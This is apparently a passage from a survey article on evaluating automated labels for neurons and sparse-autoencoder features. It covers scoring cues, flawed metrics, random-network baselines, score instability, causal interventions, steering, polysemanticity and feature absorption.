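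Some scorers pass this test. Chen cut new 64-token passages at random points for 49 of the GPT-2 features, and the best fixed position then scored only 0.015. On these passages Jev, a commercial model that picks from preset answers instead of generating text, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Even on OpenAI's neurons, where Jev averaged only 0.197, shuffling the labels lowered its score to 0.017. The labels therefore carry information about their units, and at least some models can use it.

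Shuffling labels does not remove the cue from a fuzzing test, however. For that, the marks on silent passages have to look like the marks on active ones. Chen proves that a rule using only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns on active and silent passages. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of patterns. If 95% of active passages and 5% of silent ones had a mark in the centre, TV would be at least 0.9 and a rule could reach 0.95. If the two distributions were identical, TV would be zero and every such rule would be guessing. One could achieve this by copying the mark positions of a random active passage onto each silent one, but Chen has not yet built such a test.

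The cues probably affect the level of a score more than comparisons between features. Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new ones. The new passages also differ in length and composition, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked in a fairly similar order on both sets (rank correlation 0.732), and a test whose criteria Chen fixed in advance did not show that the cue reordered them.

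The risk of a misleading score may be greater for people who train their own scorers. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Training a scorer this way therefore does little to make it learn what a label means.

### Labels that are too broad

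Shuffling helps catch labels unrelated to their units, but not labels that are nearly right, such as "the numbers 2000 and 2001" for a unit that fires only on "2000". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether the usual scoring measures detect such errors. They took units from vision and language models, along with data on where each unit's best-fitting concept was present. They then either deleted a random half of the concept's occurrences, making it too narrow, or added false occurrences at random until it was about twice as common, making it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if the score fell for more than 90% of the units, in real networks and in simulations of ideal units.

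Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. The measures behind most published label scores failed. The next table gives results on real units for some of the measures. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose correct label was known, such as the output units of an image classifier, and shows how consistently each measure ranked right labels above wrong ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.

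| Measure | Score fell when concept was too narrow | Score fell when concept was too broad | Ranking right labels above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random texts | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

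Balanced accuracy and AUROC fail to detect overly broad labels because most units fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and its label covers those 100 and 100 others. Recall, the share of activating passages that the label covers, is 1. The correct-rejection rate, the share of silent passages that the label excludes, is 99,800 out of 99,900, or 0.999, because the 100 false alarms are a tiny fraction of the silent passages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.9995, although half of the passages that fit the label do not activate the feature. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of covered passages that activate the feature. Precision here is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. On units that fired on more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except recall detected the broad label.

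Correlation passes when the test texts are a random sample and fails on the mixture of top and random texts that Bills and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the heavy sampling of strong activations, which makes the measure behave more like recall. They think this also explains why some 2023 labels with very high scores had fairly low F1 scores in an earlier audit. Using only random texts takes a lot of scoring, though. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a scorer has to go through about 25,000 tokens to find 25 active ones. Top-and-random sampling, detection and fuzzing were meant to avoid this work.

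The damage in these tests is artificial, since real labels are not wrong at random. But the results were essentially the same when the group replaced the random additions with real broader categories. The group presents the tests as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes might still have other faults.

### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

A label can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. One copy had the weights from before any training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third was randomized the same way but kept the trained token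 embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model fresh random numbers every time it occurred, which leaves nothing consistent for an SAE to find. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection results were similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

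The features suggest why. A network with random weights still computes similar values each time it processes the same token, so an SAE can easily find a direction for a particular word. In one of the untrained networks, a feature fired on the word "papers", and the explainer described it that way, noting that the word often refers to written documents. That label is correct and its score is justified. Other labels were worse. One feature fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting firm, but the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

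Some features in the trained models were more abstract, such as one that fired on phrases about economic development. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. It rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had high-entropy features with high-scoring labels.

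They conclude that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail to find such features. They recommend routinely running a randomized network as a comparison. This matters for concept translation because a labelling run could get a good average score by naming words that any network would keep apart, without finding much of what the model had learned.

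*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the subject model, freezing either its encoder or its dictionary during training. The frozen versions were only modestly worse than a fully trained SAE at reconstructing activations. A version whose dictionary could move slightly from its starting point did about as well as the fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. At classifying texts with the five most useful features, the frozen versions trailed by 3% to 8%. These results are not label scores, but they make it harder to assume that the SAE had to learn a feature because the feature has a good label.

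### Scores that change from run to run

Even if a test measures the right thing, a feature's score may change when somebody repeats it. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored about 250 features on each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They then changed one setting at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer or the wording of the label. To measure how consistent the scores were, they used the intraclass correlation,

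$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

in which the two variances describe how much scores differ between features and how much one feature's score differs between runs. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. Near 0, the differences between features are no larger than the differences between runs of the same feature, and by convention anything under 0.5 is poor.

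Drawing new passages from the same text collection changed the scores substantially. On Pythia, the ICC was −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, and all three were lower on Apertus. Rewording the label affected simulation and detection much less, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing's ICCs under rewording were only 0.24 and 0.27, and the group advises against relying on fuzzing alone. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

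The unstable scores make it risky to pick out the best-labelled features. Two sets of ten features chosen at random from 250 would share 0.4 features on average. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw shared about that many, or fewer, with the top ten on another draw. The labels' wording stayed similar across conditions even where the scores varied, so comparing labels would not have revealed the problem.

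The ICC can also be low because the features are nearly equally good, so even a little noise reorders them. That would be less worrying for the labels, but the ranking would be just as useless. The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, and the group does not claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or SAE designs.

An SAE's average label score is much more trustworthy than the score of any one label, because noise in the scores of individual features largely cancels in an average over many. In Chanin's audit, five runs of SAEBench's label test on the same SAE, each with a different random seed, gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin estimates that a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to be reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues also found stable averages.

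A stable average is less useful if it comes out nearly the same for every SAE. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, and checked which of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance. Seven did, but the label test did not. Chanin also built artificial data with known features to see whether SAEBench's measures track the true quality of an SAE. The label test could not be included because artificial features have no text for a model to describe, so its scores are repeatable but still unchecked against true quality.

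### Comparing model judges with people

In the scores' defence, people shown the same material tend to agree with the model judges. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected agreed best with fuzzing, but van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing the least stable test. The two groups implemented fuzzing differently, and the human sample was small, so it would be premature to choose between their findings on this evidence.

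Agreement with people helps show that the scorer understands the label and the passage, but not that the passages were well chosen. In the usual human study, people see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the resulting score, the share of these inputs that fit the label, is recall. In their example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pets" has a recall of 1, and so does "animals", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dogs" gets 0.67. A rater who sees only the dogs and the cat has no reason to prefer "pets" to "animals", and a model judge shown the same three pictures would agree with the rater.

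In the experiments with real units, recall did not fall for any unit when the concept became too broad. To catch this mistake, a human or automated rater also needs to see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. For a feature that rarely fires, the rater needs passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and few human studies or automatic pipelines try to find them.

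## Labels that sound right and fail stricter tests

A random sample of text contains few passages that fit a label without activating its unit, but anyone who has the label can write them on purpose. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. These labels were in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own measure, so they should have done better on this test than the rest.

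### An audit of the best neuron labels

Testing a label strictly requires first deciding what it covers. Huang and colleagues treated each label as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and in principle also "the year before 2002". The label is correct if the neuron fires on every string in the set and on no others.

To check whether a neuron fires on everything its label names, the group had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each. To check whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

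Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons failed to activate on more than a third of what their labels named, and the labels left out half of what did activate them. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the group paired labels with randomly chosen neurons. The real labels therefore carried information about their neurons, though they were far from exact.

Among the 300 labels tested, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher simulation score was no sign of a better label. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually weaker than it would be over the full range. A label scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

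The audit also held the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI had intended. It counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. It also gave each of the 20 phrases equal weight, regardless of how common the phrase is in ordinary text.

Some of the mistakes have little to do with weak activations or rare words. One neuron had the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that began "Thursday is usually reserved". It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the weekdays it didn't fire on had no "on" before them. The explainer probably based its label on the nouns in many phrases like "on Monday", but the neuron depended at least partly on the preposition.

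Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The group tested it with pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had much the same distribution for both versions. A third neuron, labelled "color-related words", fired in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not on "magenta". It also fired in a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery.

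Huang and colleagues read through 100 labels whose neurons had fired on something the label left out. In at least six cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what its label described. For example, a neuron with a label about "below" also fired on "above". Most of the others also fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, which suggests that these neurons respond to several concepts.

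A label can contain errors like these and still score above 0.8 because OpenAI scored each one on only ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Take the label "the numbers 2000 and 2001" again, for a neuron that fires only on "2000", and suppose that 1% of all texts contain "2001". The chance that at least one of the five random texts contains the false trigger is

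$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 0.049$$

So about 95% of the time, the random texts can't reveal the mistake, and a label that is wrong about half of what it names can get a perfect score. If only one text in a thousand contained "2001", the chance of catching the mistake would be about 0.5%. A tester would need about 300 random texts to have a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in 1% of texts. Sentences written from the label avoid this problem, because half of them would contain "2001". The true chance of detection is somewhat higher than 5%, because the calculation leaves out the five top texts, and a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001.

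Many labels are also too vague for any strict test. More than 30% of the 2023 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Two people could clear this up in a short conversation, but in the audit GPT-3.5 in effect decided what each label meant, and a different judge might have interpreted some labels differently. Huang and colleagues suspect that a formal language, such as a programming language, would be better than English for writing explanations.

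### Swapping a neuron's activation between two texts

A label can be right about when a neuron fires and still be a poor guide to the model, because the model may not use the neuron for the concept in the label. To find out, researchers need a causal test, in which they change the neuron's activation and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Huang and colleagues used one called the interchange intervention.

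Take a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024. The researchers first run the model on a different prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the 2023 prompt again, and when the computation reaches the neuron, they replace its activation with the recorded one. Everything later in the network proceeds as usual from the altered value. If the neuron is where the model keeps the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron did not carry the year in a form that the model uses. In symbols, the label passes if

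$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $b$ is the prompt whose answer the researchers try to change, $s$ is the prompt from which they take the activation, $z$ is the neuron's activation on $s$, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the model's run on $b$ with the neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the answer. The accuracy of the intervention is the share of prompt pairs for which the equation holds.

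The year prompt is only an illustration. The group ran twelve tasks on six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals). About 27% of OpenAI's labels are about these concepts. In one task the model completes "The capital of Canada is", and a successful swap with a prompt about another country would make it name that country's capital. The group used only prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, and tested 256 pairs per task.

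They expected a concept to involve many neurons, so they also swapped neurons in groups. Within a layer, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups of the neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words most closely.

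On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels changed the model's answer about as often as swapping random neurons, though labels about numbers did better than random. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better than both. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The test could therefore find neurons that mattered, but the labels were a poor guide to them. The group also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

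This last finding is evidence against neurons as units of analysis at least as much as against the labels. If hundreds of neurons together represent a number, swapping one will do very little even when its label is correct. The comparison with the correlated neurons is harder to explain this way, since both methods chose from the same layer. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues warned against extending it directly to models with other designs.

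### Different texts, different concepts

Some of these failures start with the texts shown to the explainer, a danger researchers knew about before anyone had automated the labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described events and opened with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

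Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction in the space of activations, or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the sets of random sentences. But each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four text collections. Both people also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything.

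Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the texts and partly to the model. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. BERT also places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection therefore tend to be close to each other and share a topic, whether or not the direction itself is meaningful. The annotators also contributed, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

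The group did find some directions with a stable meaning, along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four collections. They advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. It is uncertain how much of the problem carries over to labels for SAE features. The BERT study used one list of numbers per sentence, whereas an SAE feature has an activation at every token, so researchers can usually narrow down what it responds to. Van der Ben and colleagues found stable wording across text collections, which is mildly reassuring.

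### Removing and amplifying SAE features

SAE features are meant to be cleaner units than neurons, so one might hope for clearer causal results. The simplest causal test is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero and then runs the rest of the network. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ablates features that fire on one word and its variants, which should be the easiest to label. It measures the change in the word's logit, the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating comparable control features did.

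The effects are often small, though. For features that stand for ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of the features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers and digits had larger effects, with an average fall of 0.522 and 58% changing the logit by more than 0.1. Even the labels for such simple features were imperfect. Among 364 single-word features in GPT-2 small, 64% had a Neuronpedia label that contained the word. Some of the other 36% may still be correct, because a label can describe a word without quoting it.

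How much a feature matters also seems to depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues checked whether the word kept roughly its old rank among the predictions readable at the same layer, which they took as a sign that other features made up for the loss. With SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama models, the rank stayed within twice its old value for 96% to 98% of the features. With Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. The models also differ, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the SAEs from that of the models. But on the same Gemma models, features for the same words had different amounts of influence in two kinds of SAE.

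Redundancy of this kind makes a negative ablation result hard to interpret. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's persona, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. They switched to steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation and has an effect even if other features carry the same concept. But steering pushes the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and researchers choose its strength by convention.

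The effect of steering a feature depends a good deal on the strength used. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning text in which an AI points out that it is an AI. They steered these features at a range of strengths, alone and in groups. Steering produced a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. They conclude that the label describes when the features are active but not what they control. They also found that the model could do without any one of three features, but suppressing all three together made it produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks.

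The effect of steering can also vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction to the one intended. Coding errors can also make the test itself go wrong. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on a toy model with known features, the first version of the code treated every learned direction as pointing the same way as the true one. One pointed the opposite way, so the code steered in the wrong direction and recorded an effect of exactly zero.

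A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a chosen direction. In a minimal example, an activation has two entries. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the concept, but later layers don't use it. The output depends on the second, which is always 0 on ordinary text. A researcher takes the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a text where the activation is (1, 0) and swaps it into one where the activation is (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes, so the diagonal seems to carry the concept, but the model never uses that route without the intervention.

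Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their method. The dispute is mainly about methods that search for the best direction to swap, so it bears less on the work of Huang and colleagues, who swapped the neurons themselves without searching for a direction.

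*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 SAE studies and grades the evidence for what a label describes separately from the evidence for what a feature does in the model.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions on unseen active and silent texts | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones |
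| The feature has a certain role in the model | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controls for the SAE's reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the network |

On this scale, a label that has passed only a detection test against random passages has moderate support as a description of the feature, but no support yet as an account of its role.

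### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers often pick features for intervention by how closely their activations track some behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether such scores predict the effect of changing the feature. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem.

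A smaller case from the same work shows the reason. Suppose an activation has two entries that always take the same value, and the output equals the second entry. Across all texts the first entry predicts the output perfectly, and a regression on it gives a slope of 1. Changing the first entry alone does nothing. The quantity that Guo and colleagues recommend instead is the average

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

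in which $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ the output, $\Delta(H)$ the planned change to the activation, and $\nabla F(H)$ the gradient, which records how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each entry. In the two-entry case, the gradient is 0 for the first entry and 1 for the second, so changing the first gives $\alpha = 0$, which is correct. Computing the gradient takes one extra pass through the model for each prompt.

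The group tested both kinds of prediction on four pairs of models and SAEs, with eleven tasks. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of the cases with an effect. A regression on the feature's activation was right in 17% to 35% of them. That is worse than random guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The regression used only the activation at the last token, where many of the features never fire. Gradients describe small changes, though, and at five times a feature's highest recorded activation their predictions broke down for most features.

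Guo and colleagues did not test written labels, but their mathematical argument applies to any quantity derived from activations and outputs on natural text. Two models could behave identically on every text in a sample and still respond differently when someone changes an activation in a direction the sample doesn't cover. A label written from activating examples rests on the same kind of evidence. The group still considers discovery scores useful for finding candidate features.

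### Labels for what a unit does to the output

One remedy for labels based only on when a unit fires is to give the explainer evidence about the unit's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a good label should cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One of their features fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it pushes the model towards words about war. Neither observation describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in commercial settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They also report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several scores based on activating text and a score based on intervention.

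They tried two cheap sources of evidence about the output. One reads the answer off the weights:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a logit for each token. The highest and lowest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. In both methods, an explainer, GPT-4o mini, writes a label from the list of tokens.

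Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each label against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, for comparison, two random features, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of generated text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

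Labels from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Explainers that received all the evidence did best overall. The stronger results on the output test were still only about 66% for SAE features in the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) and 45% to 50% for features in the feed-forward layers. The group calls the output test fairly noisy. The input test is lenient because a label passes with any difference in the right direction.

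One study compared two labels for each of 100 features, one from activating examples and one from the weights. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they described different aspects that fitted together, and for another 23% the label from the weights was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The study included only labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among labels in general.

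Evidence about the output can also help label features that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts from the tokens associated with each one. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Many had failed to fire because the text sample was too narrow. But these labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they would be a poor fit for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

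Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave out the explainer and the text sample. They read the decoder weights in the same way, and compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's representation of each input token to find what would activate the feature. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the output tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They count a feature as having a token meaning if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its influence falls on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models passed. The thresholds are partly a matter of choice, and failing the test doesn't make a feature meaningless.

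Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by ablation. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a feature with a token meaning changed the logit of its main token more than removing a matched feature without one. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These effects are much larger than Cho and colleagues' averages. One likely reason is that Liu and Deng removed each feature on the text that activates it most, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where it activates. The controls are also a somewhat weak test, because their weights don't point at particular tokens as those of the chosen features do.

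Other features have much of their effect inside the network. Attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it, and some features change what kinds of information a token draws on or how much attention it receives from later tokens. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights. When they removed these features, the targeted attention changed more than it did for matched controls in 88% to 100% of cases, with the median ratio between 9 and 2,161. Neither a list of promoted tokens nor a set of activating texts would show this effect. In the Gemma 2 models, features without a token meaning were generally more involved in attention than features with one.

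## Units that do not stand for one concept

A good explainer with good evidence will still write a poor label if the unit does not correspond to a single concept. If the neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text gets a quarter of its activity from each, the label "Korean text" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4. A label broad enough to cover all four, such as "text", has a recall of 1, but if the neuron fires on 1% of tokens, its precision is 0.01 and its F1 about 0.02. A list of all four would score well, but someone who sees the neuron fire would know only that one of four unrelated things is probably present.

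Researchers turned to SAEs largely to avoid units that mix concepts. SAE features seem to mix concepts less often than neurons, but they fail to match concepts in other ways, and testing labels one feature at a time misses most of these failures.

### Measuring polysemanticity

Researchers usually judge polysemanticity from what makes a unit fire. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds a causal condition, defining a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. A neuron that fires on Korean text would not count as representing Korean if later layers ignored its activation on that text. This standard is hard to apply to neurons one at a time, because the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

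*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) measures only the activating side. The researchers collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activity, use a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and sort the passages into five clusters by similarity. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. If the five labels have similar meanings, the unit probably responds to one concept, and if they differ widely, it is probably polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI listed in 2023 as possibly monosemantic (responding to one concept), received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. In a very small check, one of the researchers rated six units without seeing the generated labels, and the ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure.

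The same work allows a rough comparison of neurons with SAE features. For each label, the group generated passages that fit it and calculated the AUC, the probability that such a passage activates the unit more strongly than a control passage. An uninformative label scores about 0.5. The last row gives scores for single labels from earlier methods, OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' for the rest.

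| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single label | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The group concludes that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features. Yet the Gemma Scope features had the most similar sets of labels at every layer tested, which suggests they were the least polysemantic. Both findings could be true, because a feature may respond to one thing that its labels don't describe.

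The AUC may also be biased against SAE features. As printed, the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that rarely fires will often be at zero on both passages. If the code works the same way, this could explain the SAE features' average of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. But simulation scores were much higher for SAE features than for neurons. Neither comparison holds the subject model fixed, so the evidence that SAEs reduce the mixture of concepts is stronger than the evidence that they make units easier to label.

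### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may contain separate features for algebra and geometry in place of one for mathematics, which researchers call splitting. Each narrower feature can have an accurate label, but if the model treats mathematics as one concept, nobody will find that concept by reading the labels one by one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes splitting as wasteful, since the SAE uses up features on variations of a concept it already has.

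Absorption is harder to notice. A feature appears to track a general concept but does not fire on certain examples, because a more specific feature fires on them instead. In Jin and colleagues' illustration, a feature for words that start with S does not fire on "short" and "small", which have their own features. The accurate label would be "words that start with S, except short and small".

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction $\mathbf{g}$ and whatever is specific to the word "short" as a direction $\mathbf{s}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $\mathbf{g}$ on "snake" and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ on "short". A dictionary containing $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ reconstructs "short" with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary containing $\mathbf{g}$ and the combined direction $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$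 reconstructs it equally well with one feature at strength 1.41. The second dictionary has the lower penalty, and its $\mathbf{g}$ feature is silent on "short". Jin and colleagues show that this holds generally, because for any positive strengths $a$ and $b$

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} < a+b$$

Training also favors the combined direction in SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, because that direction takes up one of the K places instead of two.

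One of the experts who tested *DECODE*, a system for diagnosing labels, found a real case in Gemma 2 9B. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and another feature fired only on "state". Each feature's label fairly described the passages that activated it, such as "references to 'state'" for the narrower one. The expert noticed the gap only by reading the two sets of passages side by side.

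Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that found absorption in hundreds of SAEs. Because of absorption, an inactive feature does not show that its concept is absent, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues also make. Someone using labels to monitor a model would miss "short" every time if they relied on the "starts with S" feature.

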